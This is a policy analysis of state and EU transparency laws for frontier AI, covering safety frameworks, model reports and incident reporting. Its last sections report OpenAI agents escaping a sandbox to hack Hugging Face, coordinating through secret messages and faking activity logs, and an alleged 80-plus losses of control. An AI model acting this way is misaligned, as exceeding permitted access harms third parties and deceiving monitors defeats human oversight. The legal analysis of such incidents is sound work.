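Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers, so grades may still have changed what restaurants did. *Digitizing Disclosure* provides some support for this. It reports that in San Francisco, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to others. An alert about the worst violations cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert. But grades are useful only if the inspections behind them are reliable. In *Fudging the Nudge*,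 a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Ho had already found serious flaws in how cities designed and ran their grading systems.

### Company accounts

Since the 1930s, the United States has required companies that sell securities to the public to disclose their finances. In an early study of the effect, George Stigler compared new stock issues from the 1920s with issues from around 1950 and found no important improvement in quality. Another early study, by George Benston, found no measurable effect on share prices or investors' risk. These comparisons were crude, because the Depression and a world war had also changed the economy.

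Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz had a better opportunity to study the effects of reporting rules when regulators extended them to small companies quoted on the Over the Counter Bulletin Board. Some of these companies already filed reports and others did not, so the rule affected them differently. According to Fung and colleagues, the study found that many smaller companies refused to comply and moved to a less regulated market. It also found that share prices fell around the announcements for companies that left or had to start filing, but rose for companies that had been filing all along.

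The most likely explanation is that disclosure was expensive for small companies, while investors came to trust the remaining market more. The first part supports exempting small AI developers. The second may explain why a leading developer would welcome a law that makes its rivals publish what it already publishes. The exits are also a warning for AI regulation, because a lab like the invented Birch can avoid a transparency report by not releasing its model.

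Fung and colleagues concluded from later research that financial disclosure reduces investors' risks and improves corporate governance, but companies can still manipulate what they report. One study of quarterly results found far fewer small losses than small profits, which suggests that managers adjusted their accounts to avoid reporting a loss. Enron hid enormous losses despite audits and criminal penalties, which California's AI law lacks.

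### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" (quoted by Ho and colleagues). They argue that it depends on three difficult steps. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to explain it well, and ordinary people have to read, understand and use it. People rarely do, because they face too many decisions and would rather not study for each one. Long disclosures overwhelm them, and even short ones compete with hundreds of others for their attention.

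Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that lawmakers keep passing these laws because disclosure costs the government little and provokes little opposition, so when one disclosure requirement fails, the easiest response is to add another. This explanation should worry supporters of the state AI laws, which passed after more demanding bills had failed.

Defenders of disclosure usually reply that the criticism applies mainly to ordinary consumers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote largely about disclosures meant to help inexperienced people deal with specialists. Investors, regulators and campaign groups have the time and training to use complicated information.

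Safety data sheets for workplace chemicals are good evidence that disclosure can work even when the people it is meant to protect don't use it much. According to Fung and colleagues, workers understood only about 60% of the information and made little use of it. But in an early survey, 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals. Similarly, few borrowers look at mortgage data, but community groups and bank regulators use them to find discrimination. Regulators also consider a bank's lending record when it applies to merge, and banks tended to improve their lending before applying.

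Expert readers may not be enough without some legal power. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*, concludes that environmental disclosure laws largely fail and that those with legal mechanisms show the most promise. It accepts that securities disclosure has unusual advantages, including professional advisers and market prices that respond quickly. It warns that complicated data can give sophisticated groups an advantage while doing little for the communities at risk.

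Drinking water is a partial exception. A 1996 law required suppliers to mail information about their violations to the households they served. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) cite an earlier estimate that this cut violations in Massachusetts by 30–44%. Few households could change their supplier, so embarrassment or political pressure may explain the drop. The message was also unusually simple, because the government had already set the limits and suppliers only had to report that they had broken one. Baker and colleagues' own research found firmer evidence for the basic duty to disclose than for the extra duties to mail the report or post it online.

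### Making companies write and follow a plan

California's requirement that large developers follow their own safety frameworks is an example of what Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called "management-based regulation" in 2003. Under this approach, the government requires each company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, instead of requiring particular equipment or setting a maximum level of pollution.

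The approach is most useful when companies differ too much for a single technical rule and regulators cannot easily measure the result. Both are true of frontier AI. But a company can write an impressive plan that commits it to little, or ignore the plan once inspectors have seen it.

Food safety is the standard example. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a producer identifies the steps at which food could become contaminated, sets limits for each and keeps records. Southern California's egg producers adopted such plans during the salmonella outbreak, along with testing and vaccination. Ho and colleagues think this program probably played a substantial part in ending the outbreak. Some of the fall in illness that people credited to restaurant grades may therefore have come from safety plans on farms. But the producers had a strong reason to make the plans work, because the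 outbreak was threatening their business.

The best statistical evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals, for which fourteen states adopted management-based laws in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective*, Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to the laws with the rest. Plants that had to plan cut their releases more and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. This is encouraging, but the study relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, which has self-reported figures and reporting thresholds. States that chose to pass such laws may also have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

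The chemical plants had to report their releases as well as make plans, so researchers could check whether planning helped. Catastrophic risk from AI has no comparable measure, so although California can find out whether a developer followed its framework, it will have a much harder time telling whether that made anyone safer.

### Tobacco and energy companies

Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco industry's history to argue for verification. Tobacco companies drowned out independent research linking smoking to lung cancer at moments when policymakers might have acted on it. Weaker federal rules limited states that tried to respond more forcefully. One of those rules was a 1965 disclosure law that required a mild warning on cigarette packs and barred states from requiring a different one.

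Energy companies predicted potentially irreversible harm from climate change in internal documents and simulations. Bommasani and colleagues make the plausible but untestable argument that stronger outside assessment could have helped policymakers make better decisions.

These cases are good evidence that a company may hide what it knows, but they do not show that a law like California's would make the company disclose it. A tobacco company could have published a plan for managing health risks and kept its research secret. A ban on false statements would have been more useful, given the companies' public denials. But a prosecutor would have needed internal documents to show that the companies knew the truth, and probably a whistleblower or a court order to get them.

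Bommasani and colleagues also cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt rules as examples of regulation that worked. All three rely mainly on binding requirements, so they support safety standards more than disclosure.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The record suggests six conditions that make disclosure more likely to change conduct.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI |
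|---|---|---|
| Readers can understand the information and act on it | Employers used chemical safety sheets, but workers mostly did not | Partly met: officials and researchers can, but most of the people at risk cannot |
| Readers can compare companies | Financial accounts follow a common format | Mostly unmet: developers choose their own tests and risk thresholds |
| The company cares about the reaction | Banks improved their lending before mergers | Partly met: developers compete for customers, staff and investment |
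| The information arrives before the decision | Notice of factory closures came too late | Partly met: reports on internal use can come before a release |
| Someone checks the information | Auditors check company accounts, but few people checked toxic release data | Mostly unmet, except under Illinois's audit rule |
| A government can act on what it learns | State targets went with lower toxic releases at refineries | Partly met: New York can make rules, while California mostly relies on its legislature |

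Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, whereas the toxic release data covered thousands of plants. This advantage, which the table leaves out, means that a few dozen specialists could read everything these companies publish, and journalists could report what the specialists found. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection about overloaded consumers is therefore much weaker here.

Customers are less likely to help. Someone who avoids a dirty restaurant protects their own health, but a business that gives up the most capable model for a safer one bears the whole loss in capability and gets almost none of the safety benefit, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. Pollution disclosure has the same problem, and it seems to have worked mainly through governments.

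It will also be hard to judge from outcomes whether transparency laws for AI work. Restaurant inspections and factory chemical releases provide regular data, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, or may happen only once. Several years without one could reflect excellent safety plans or good luck. Reports of smaller incidents can provide some of the missing evidence, as they do in aviation and nuclear power.

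## Writing the duty to publish safety plans and model reports

Disclosure works best when outsiders can understand what a company publishes, check it, and compare it with what other companies publish. A frontier AI law's ability to make this possible depends heavily on how it words the duty to publish. California sets out its duty in a single section of the state's code, which Public.Law reproduces as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

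### What SB 53 requires

#### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds to identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
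3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
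9. governing the company so that it actually does these things
10. managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Because a developer must describe only its "approaches", the fifth topic, for example, does not oblige it to hire outside testers. A company that wrote "we decide case by case whether to involve outsiders" would arguably have covered the topic.

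The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The law does not define "material", and no official has to approve the justification.

#### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains information that would mostly appear on an ordinary product page: the company's website, contact details for the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

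Large developers have to add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their framework
- the results
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else they did to follow the framework for this model

Developers can put all of this in a system card or model card, the longer technical documents that many already publish with their models.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give a model to outside testers without publishing a report.

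This section does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. A developer could report that a model had failed its safety tests and release it the same day. That would break the law only if the company had promised in its framework to hold such a model back.

#### Private summaries about internal use

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to the text AGORA reproduces, the office may show these summaries only to staff with a specific need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

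The duty covers only assessments a developer has carried out, so a developer that never assesses the risks from its internal use has nothing to send. It would probably be breaking its own framework, though, which has to explain how it manages those risks.

#### Redactions

A company may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

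"Necessary" is a strict standard, but the section doesn't assign anyone to compare the two versions. A company can also keep a secret more easily by writing in general terms, because it then has nothing to redact and doesn't have to explain what it left out.

#### False statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

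The ban covers more than the documents a company must publish, so it could apply to a blog post or an executive's interview. But it does not require the company to disclose bad news unless staying silent would make something else the company said misleading.

### A standard the company writes for itself

SB 53's central choice is to have each company set its own safety standard, which the state then enforces. The legislature chose the topics the standards must cover and left almost all of the content to the developers.

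The best argument for leaving the content of safety plans out of the statute is that it has to change quickly. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, reported in its December 2025 framework that outside assessors had found its models less capable at offensive hacking than a human professional. It therefore relied on its ordinary policy of refusing criminal requests. Six months later, the company replaced that framework with one that called AI-accelerated hacking a core risk and said frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help (xAI, 2026). A statute based on the December judgment would have been out of date by the summer.

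The weakness is that a developer can be punished for breaking a promise in its safety plan but not for promising too little. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that answers more than 1% of a set of dangerous questions, and a second promises only "appropriate safeguards". The first breaks the law if it releases a model that answers 1.2%, while the second probably doesn't even if its model answers 10%. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise developers to leave numbers out of their plans.

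Companies do face some pressure not to publish an empty framework. Customers, staff and journalists may notice, and a company that publishes no thresholds at all has not covered the second topic. But these pressures are weaker and less predictable than a fine.

#### Two sets of documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep the document the law covers separate from their voluntary safety policy. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework and said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

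There are legitimate reasons for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A company may also be willing to try out ambitious ideas in a document that cannot lead to a fine.

Still, the separation limits what the law achieves. The duty to comply most naturally applies only to the document that the company designates as its framework. A company that lied about following its voluntary policy could still be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but it could weaken that policy without publicly justifying the change. Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures that companies cannot quietly abandon their commitments later, which is true of commitments in the compliance document, but those may not be the most demanding ones.

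#### Minimum standards

A legislature could let a regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in the New York State Senate that would require the state's frontier AI office to adopt such standards by July 1, 2028, and review them every year. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

This would directly address weak promises, but it would also add binding safety standards to a disclosure law. The office would need to know what level of risk is unreasonable and which tests reveal it. A more modest bill, also before the New York State Senate, would have an outside verifier identify where a framework needs more clarity and detail.

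A third option is to require measurable promises without setting their level. The statute could require each large developer to name at least one test and one numerical limit for every type of catastrophic risk. Companies could still choose easy tests, but readers could see that they had.

### How other laws and proposals differ

| Law or proposal | Safety plan | Model report | Regular report on internal use |
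|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public; how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Public, at release | Private summary; the developer can set the schedule |
| Amended RAISE Act | Public; "in detail", how it "handles" the same topics | As in California | Private summary; the regulator must agree to any schedule other than every three months |
| SB 315 | Public from January 2028; California's wording | As in California, with large developers' summaries in machine-readable form | As in New York |
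| EU Code of Practice | Full version to the regulator; public summary where necessary | Full version to the regulator; public summary where necessary | No separate report |
| Anthropic's proposal | Public | Public, at release, with updates after substantial changes | Not among its core points |

#### New York and Illinois

The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, is slightly more demanding than California's law. It requires a company to describe in detail how it *handles* a problem, which suggests an account of what the company does. California's law requires a company to describe how it *approaches* a problem, which it can do by stating its philosophy.

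An earlier version of California's SB 53 called for a protocol that described testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the California Legislature's summaries of successive drafts. The September 2025 amendments replaced that phrase with "approaches".

The difference may be larger than it looks, because New York's Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to explain how much detail is enough. Companies will probably want to publish one framework for all three states. If they do, the strictest wording would in effect apply in all three.

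Illinois's main addition to the publication duties is the machine-readable format, which its General Assembly included "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format would let researchers automatically track which tests a company has added or dropped. It helps less with comparing companies, because each developer still chooses its own tests.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, is based mainly on that chapter and illustrates what it involves. The example has sections on independent external assessors, monitoring after release, how the company allocates responsibility and resources, and model reports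 that the developer keeps up to date.

Companies send the full documents to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive material.

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as both its safety framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. European officials are therefore entitled to a fuller account than anyone in California gets.

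#### Anthropic's proposal

In July 2025, nearly three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law. Covered companies would publish a secure development framework explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, as well as harm from models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions. They would also publish a system card with each model, summarizing the tests, results and safeguards. The law would make it illegal to lie about compliance with the framework or to punish employees who raised concerns about violations.

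Anthropic wanted the standards to be "flexible, lightweight requirements" that could change as best practice developed. It also wanted them to apply only to established developers of the most capable models. It later endorsed SB 53.

The proposal would have required little new work from Anthropic, which already published most of these documents. That is a reason to examine what the proposal leaves out. One omission is private reports on internal use, which California added. These reports cover a period when outsiders have almost no other way to learn about a model.

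### The drafter's choices

#### Public or confidential

Publication helps a small government staff because academics, journalists, customers and rival companies can read a developer's framework and may spot problems that officials missed. These readers can also see whether the government is ignoring a problem.

Attackers and competitors can also read what a company publishes. A detailed account of which questions get past a biology filter, for example, would help people evade it. A confidential report can include such details, but its value depends on whether the officials who receive it can understand it and act on it.

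A drafter can require a public document with the main commitments and results and a fuller confidential version for the regulator. California's confidential channel covers only developers' internal use of their models, and the state receives only summaries. Its provision on sharing reports with other parts of government covers incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention these summaries. New York expressly lets its office share such summaries with other agencies, including the attorney general.

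#### General or detailed

California's legislature declared in the Act that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks "have weak teeth". They sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

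Tests become obsolete as models improve, so a statute that is too detailed could make companies spend time on tests that are no longer informative. But a law can require companies to disclose certain kinds of detail without choosing the tests. To judge a threshold, a reader needs to know which test the company used, whether the safeguards were switched on, what result would count as too dangerous, and who decides what happens next.

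#### At each release or at fixed intervals

If developers must publish a model report at release, the public gets the report when people start using the model. The requirement is also easy to enforce, because anyone can see that a model is out and look for its report.

Tying the report to the release can lead developers to rush it, though. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, and five days later the company issued a revision that corrected the results of four tests, including one that measures honesty. Publishing corrections is good practice, and SB 53 does not expressly require it, but readers may have used the wrong results before the revision came out.

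Regular reports, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favored, also cover what a company learns between releases and what happens to models it never releases. But a dangerous discovery could go unreported for months until the next one is due. Using both kinds of report is not very burdensome if the regular one only has to describe what has changed.

#### Released models only, or internal ones too

A developer may use its most capable model for months before anyone outside the company can try it. A law that covered only released models would miss whatever went wrong in that time.

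The case for confidentiality is also strongest here. A public report on an unreleased model would show competitors and foreign intelligence services what the company has and perhaps where its defenses are weak. California requires companies to describe their methods publicly and to submit summaries of their assessments privately, which seems a reasonable compromise.

The statute relies on companies interpreting "internal use" broadly. OpenAI's framework applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The statute covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives circumvention only as an example. A reader cannot tell from OpenAI's wording which internal cases count.

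#### Published specifications of intended behavior

None of the three state laws requires a developer to publish a model spec. The "intended uses" in a transparency report might include writing software, but unlike a model spec, they would not show a user whether the model is meant to refuse an illegal request or report it to someone.

The Future of Life Institute praises Anthropic for publishing both its model specs and its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. Ordinary users can compare a spec with what the model does, which they can't do with most safety documents. If a chatbot gives slanted political answers, the spec helps show whether the company intended them. A company would also take a risk by publishing one spec while secretly training the model to follow another, at least if the difference was relevant to catastrophic risk.

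A spec describes how a company wants its model to behave, but the most serious failures are those in which the model does something else. These failures may also be too rare to show up in ordinary use. Requiring a company to publish an existing spec would cost little and be fairly easy to justify, but requiring it to write one that addressed disputed moral questions might meet more resistance in court, since that would go beyond plain facts about a product.

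### Reading xAI's framework against the statute

xAI's first framework under SB 53 is a good test of what these duties produce, because it is short, declares that it complies with the Act and includes numerical limits. The company last updated it on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect. The table compares it with the ten statutory topics.

| Topic | What xAI wrote | What an outsider could check |
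|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | It refers to standards from NIST and ISO and to industry practices | Little, because it does not list which parts it follows |
| 2. Thresholds | Two limits, on answers to restricted questions and on dishonesty | The second, using a public test |
| 3. Safeguards | Training to refuse, system prompts, and filters for dangerous biology and chemistry | Some, by putting questions to Grok |
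| 4. Review before use | It reviews test results and safeguards, but benefits may outweigh risks | Almost nothing |
| 5. Third parties | It "may" give outside testers unredacted documents | Nothing, because it promises nothing definite |
| 6. Updates | It will update the framework before major new capabilities and after incidents | Whether updates appear, but not when a modified model needs a new report |
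| 7. Security | It can stop a motivated thief who is not working for a state | Only a failure, if a theft became public |
| 8. Incidents | Staff watch for threats, and it "may" shut down a system or contact the police | Very little |
| 9. Governance | "Risk owners" handle risks and carry out periodic audits | Almost nothing, because it does not identify them |
| 10. Internal use | It reviews risks such as evasion of oversight before a wide rollout | Nothing, unless the state acts on the private summaries |

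xAI therefore had something to write on every topic, and an outsider could check very little of it. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "may". A company that says it *may* publish its test results has kept its word whether it publishes them or not.

#### The two numerical limits

The first limit is on the share of restricted biology and chemistry questions that a model answers. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20, so a model could answer 49 of 1,000 such questions and pass.

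xAI developed this test with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and kept it internal. That is sensible, since a public list of dangerous questions could itself be useful to an attacker. But the framework does not explain how hard the questions are, or whether the testers also tried to trick the model. If xAI reported a rate of 3%, the public would have to trust it. The limit would still have some value, because a reported rate of 7% would be an admission that the company had broken its own rule, and a false report of 3% would be illegal.

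The second limit uses MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50%. Researchers with access to Grok could run the test themselves, so this is the easiest promise in the framework to check. It is also very weak, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

xAI had used the same limit in an earlier framework in 2025. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned models. That probably goes a little too far, because overseers need to know whether they can believe what a model tells them. But a model that passes this limit could still be far too dishonest to trust.

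The statute calls for thresholds that identify dangerous *capabilities*, but xAI's two limits measure whether a model refuses and whether it is honest. xAI also named four tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, covering virology, laboratory procedures, hacking and weapons-related topics, but did not say what score on any of them would be too high. By contrast, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every company policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. California's attorney general could argue that xAI had not fully covered the second topic. xAI could reply that it only had to describe its approach, and that it had said it planned to add more thresholds.

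#### From the framework to the model card

To check whether xAI kept to its limits, a reader needs the report on a particular model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses the model's dangerous capabilities in accordance with the December framework. The law should work this way, with the company setting a limit in one document and reporting a result in another so that readers can compare them.

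The comparison is possible only while the framework states a limit. xAI's next framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, contains neither number. Removing them looks like a material change, so California law would require xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. The new framework does not include one, though the law allows a company to publish it separately.

Some parts of the new framework are firmer. xAI now says it *will* carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable". The public cannot see whether the yearly assessment takes place, but an official or auditor could ask for it.

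The term "acceptable" is harder to check. xAI writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and adds safety margins. OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, contains the same sentence but also describes the tiers. In its second tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI still reserves the right to make a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a tier. xAI's framework describes no tiers, so a reader cannot tell what level of risk the company would refuse to accept.

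When xAI corrected Grok 4.6's MASK result in August, the June framework no longer gave readers a limit to compare it with.

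## Writing the duty to report incidents and the protection for whistleblowers

Safety frameworks and transparency reports cover a company's plans and its new models. The government also needs to hear when something goes wrong, so all three state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California and Illinois also protect some employees who report dangers. The first major test of the reporting requirement came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. California officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

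### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition. In the text AGORA reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. **Theft or tampering.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
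3. **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories all require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, although few events would matter more to a government. The second category adds little, because officials would hear anyway about a disaster with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*,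 call this an "exceptionally high bar" for a duty that places so little burden on developers.

California's definition of a reportable incident was once wider. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the requirement of actual harm among the late amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, those amendments added the words "death or bodily injury" to the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The Act's whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of weights that damages only property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but does not affect what the company has to report.

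### Deadlines and recipients

A California developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office takes these reports confidentially, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee gives the example of a company that detects that its model helped develop a bioweapon. That company would still have to report to the office within 15 days.

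The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer that learned thieves were about to use its stolen weights to hurt people might therefore have no duty under this rule until someone was hurt.

| Law | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| Amended RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has |
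| SB 315 | 72 hours | When the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |

The Illinois statute, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets the reporting deadline at 72 hours, though some accounts give it as 15 days. New York and Illinois also have California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

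New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. When the deadline starts to run can matter as much as its length. A company could argue that it "discovered" an incident only when its investigation ended, whereas a "reasonable belief" can arise much earlier. Illinois uses reasonable belief alone. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists both starting points, joined by "or", so a company might claim the later one.

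A developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, as business groups objected, but it has to report very little: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use. It can amend the report later. The drawback is that officials may not learn what caused the incident or whether the company has fixed the problem.

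The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then provide updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day category, which has no equivalent in the American laws, includes cyberattacks and stolen model weights and applies even if no one is injured.

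All three states may let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead if it is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept one only if the standard also required outside audits.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and it had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data, apparently to get help with the test.

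The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that an outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

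Nobody has alleged a death or an injury. The table applies each part of California's definition, the only one of the three in force at the time.

| Part of the definition | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| Theft or tampering that hurts someone | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not, because the known damage was far too small |
| Loss of control that hurts someone | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
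| Deception: techniques used against the developer's controls or monitoring | Probably |
| Deception: outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Probably |
| Deception: materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Only the deception category could have made the event reportable, and the developer has to find that every part of that category applies. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

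The exception for evaluations probably does not apply either. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, saying the law covers incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation".

Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the most difficult to satisfy, because an attack with limited damage and no injuries is far from mass casualties. But the statute requires evidence of increased risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control. Hundreds of agents doing both at once seems like fairly good evidence. OpenAI could reply that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it.

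California's emergency office took the narrower view. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His conclusion looks less secure since the later report about the faked logs. Even so, a company's lawyer could reasonably have advised against filing. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to provide the information needed to judge such events, but this definition requires the company to judge them before reporting.

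A report would not have revealed much anyway. California would have received a short confidential statement, possibly after OpenAI had published its own account. The public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, but OpenAI decided their scope. It limited the outside investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May.

Other definitions would have come closer to covering the break-in. An earlier version of New York's bill counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as an incident, according to the National Law Review. It still required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as quoted by the law firm Willkie (2025). The EU's five-day category fits best, although one of the two models involved was unreleased, which might complicate applying it.

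OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### More than 80 losses of control

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general business and nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also describes attacks on public websites, on foreign government databases of health information and on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

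The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

These are one side's allegations, and "lost control" could describe anything from a minor lapse to a serious attack. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. But if the allegation is true and none of the 80 events injured anyone, the loss-of-control category did not require OpenAI to report any of them. The attorney general's office apparently had to learn the number through an investigation, and still could not find out how serious the events were. A reporting law should routinely provide both the number and the severity of such events.

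Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those events either.

### Too few reports or too many

A narrow definition of a reportable incident can miss warnings, while a broad one can bury officials in trivial reports and take up engineers' time. A spokesperson for California's emergency office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since an ordinary theft of employees' passwords may have nothing to do with frontier AI, but a definition could exclude such a theft and still include the Hugging Face attack.

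Over-reporting is not yet the more serious danger because there are so few frontier developers. If ten companies each reported 80 events a year, a small team could read all 800. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimated that the emergency office's work under the Act might cost in the low millions of dollars a year. The number of reports would become unmanageable if the law covered every time an agent tried to exceed its permissions. It might be better to require a report when an agent gains access to someone else's computers or when someone steals model weights.

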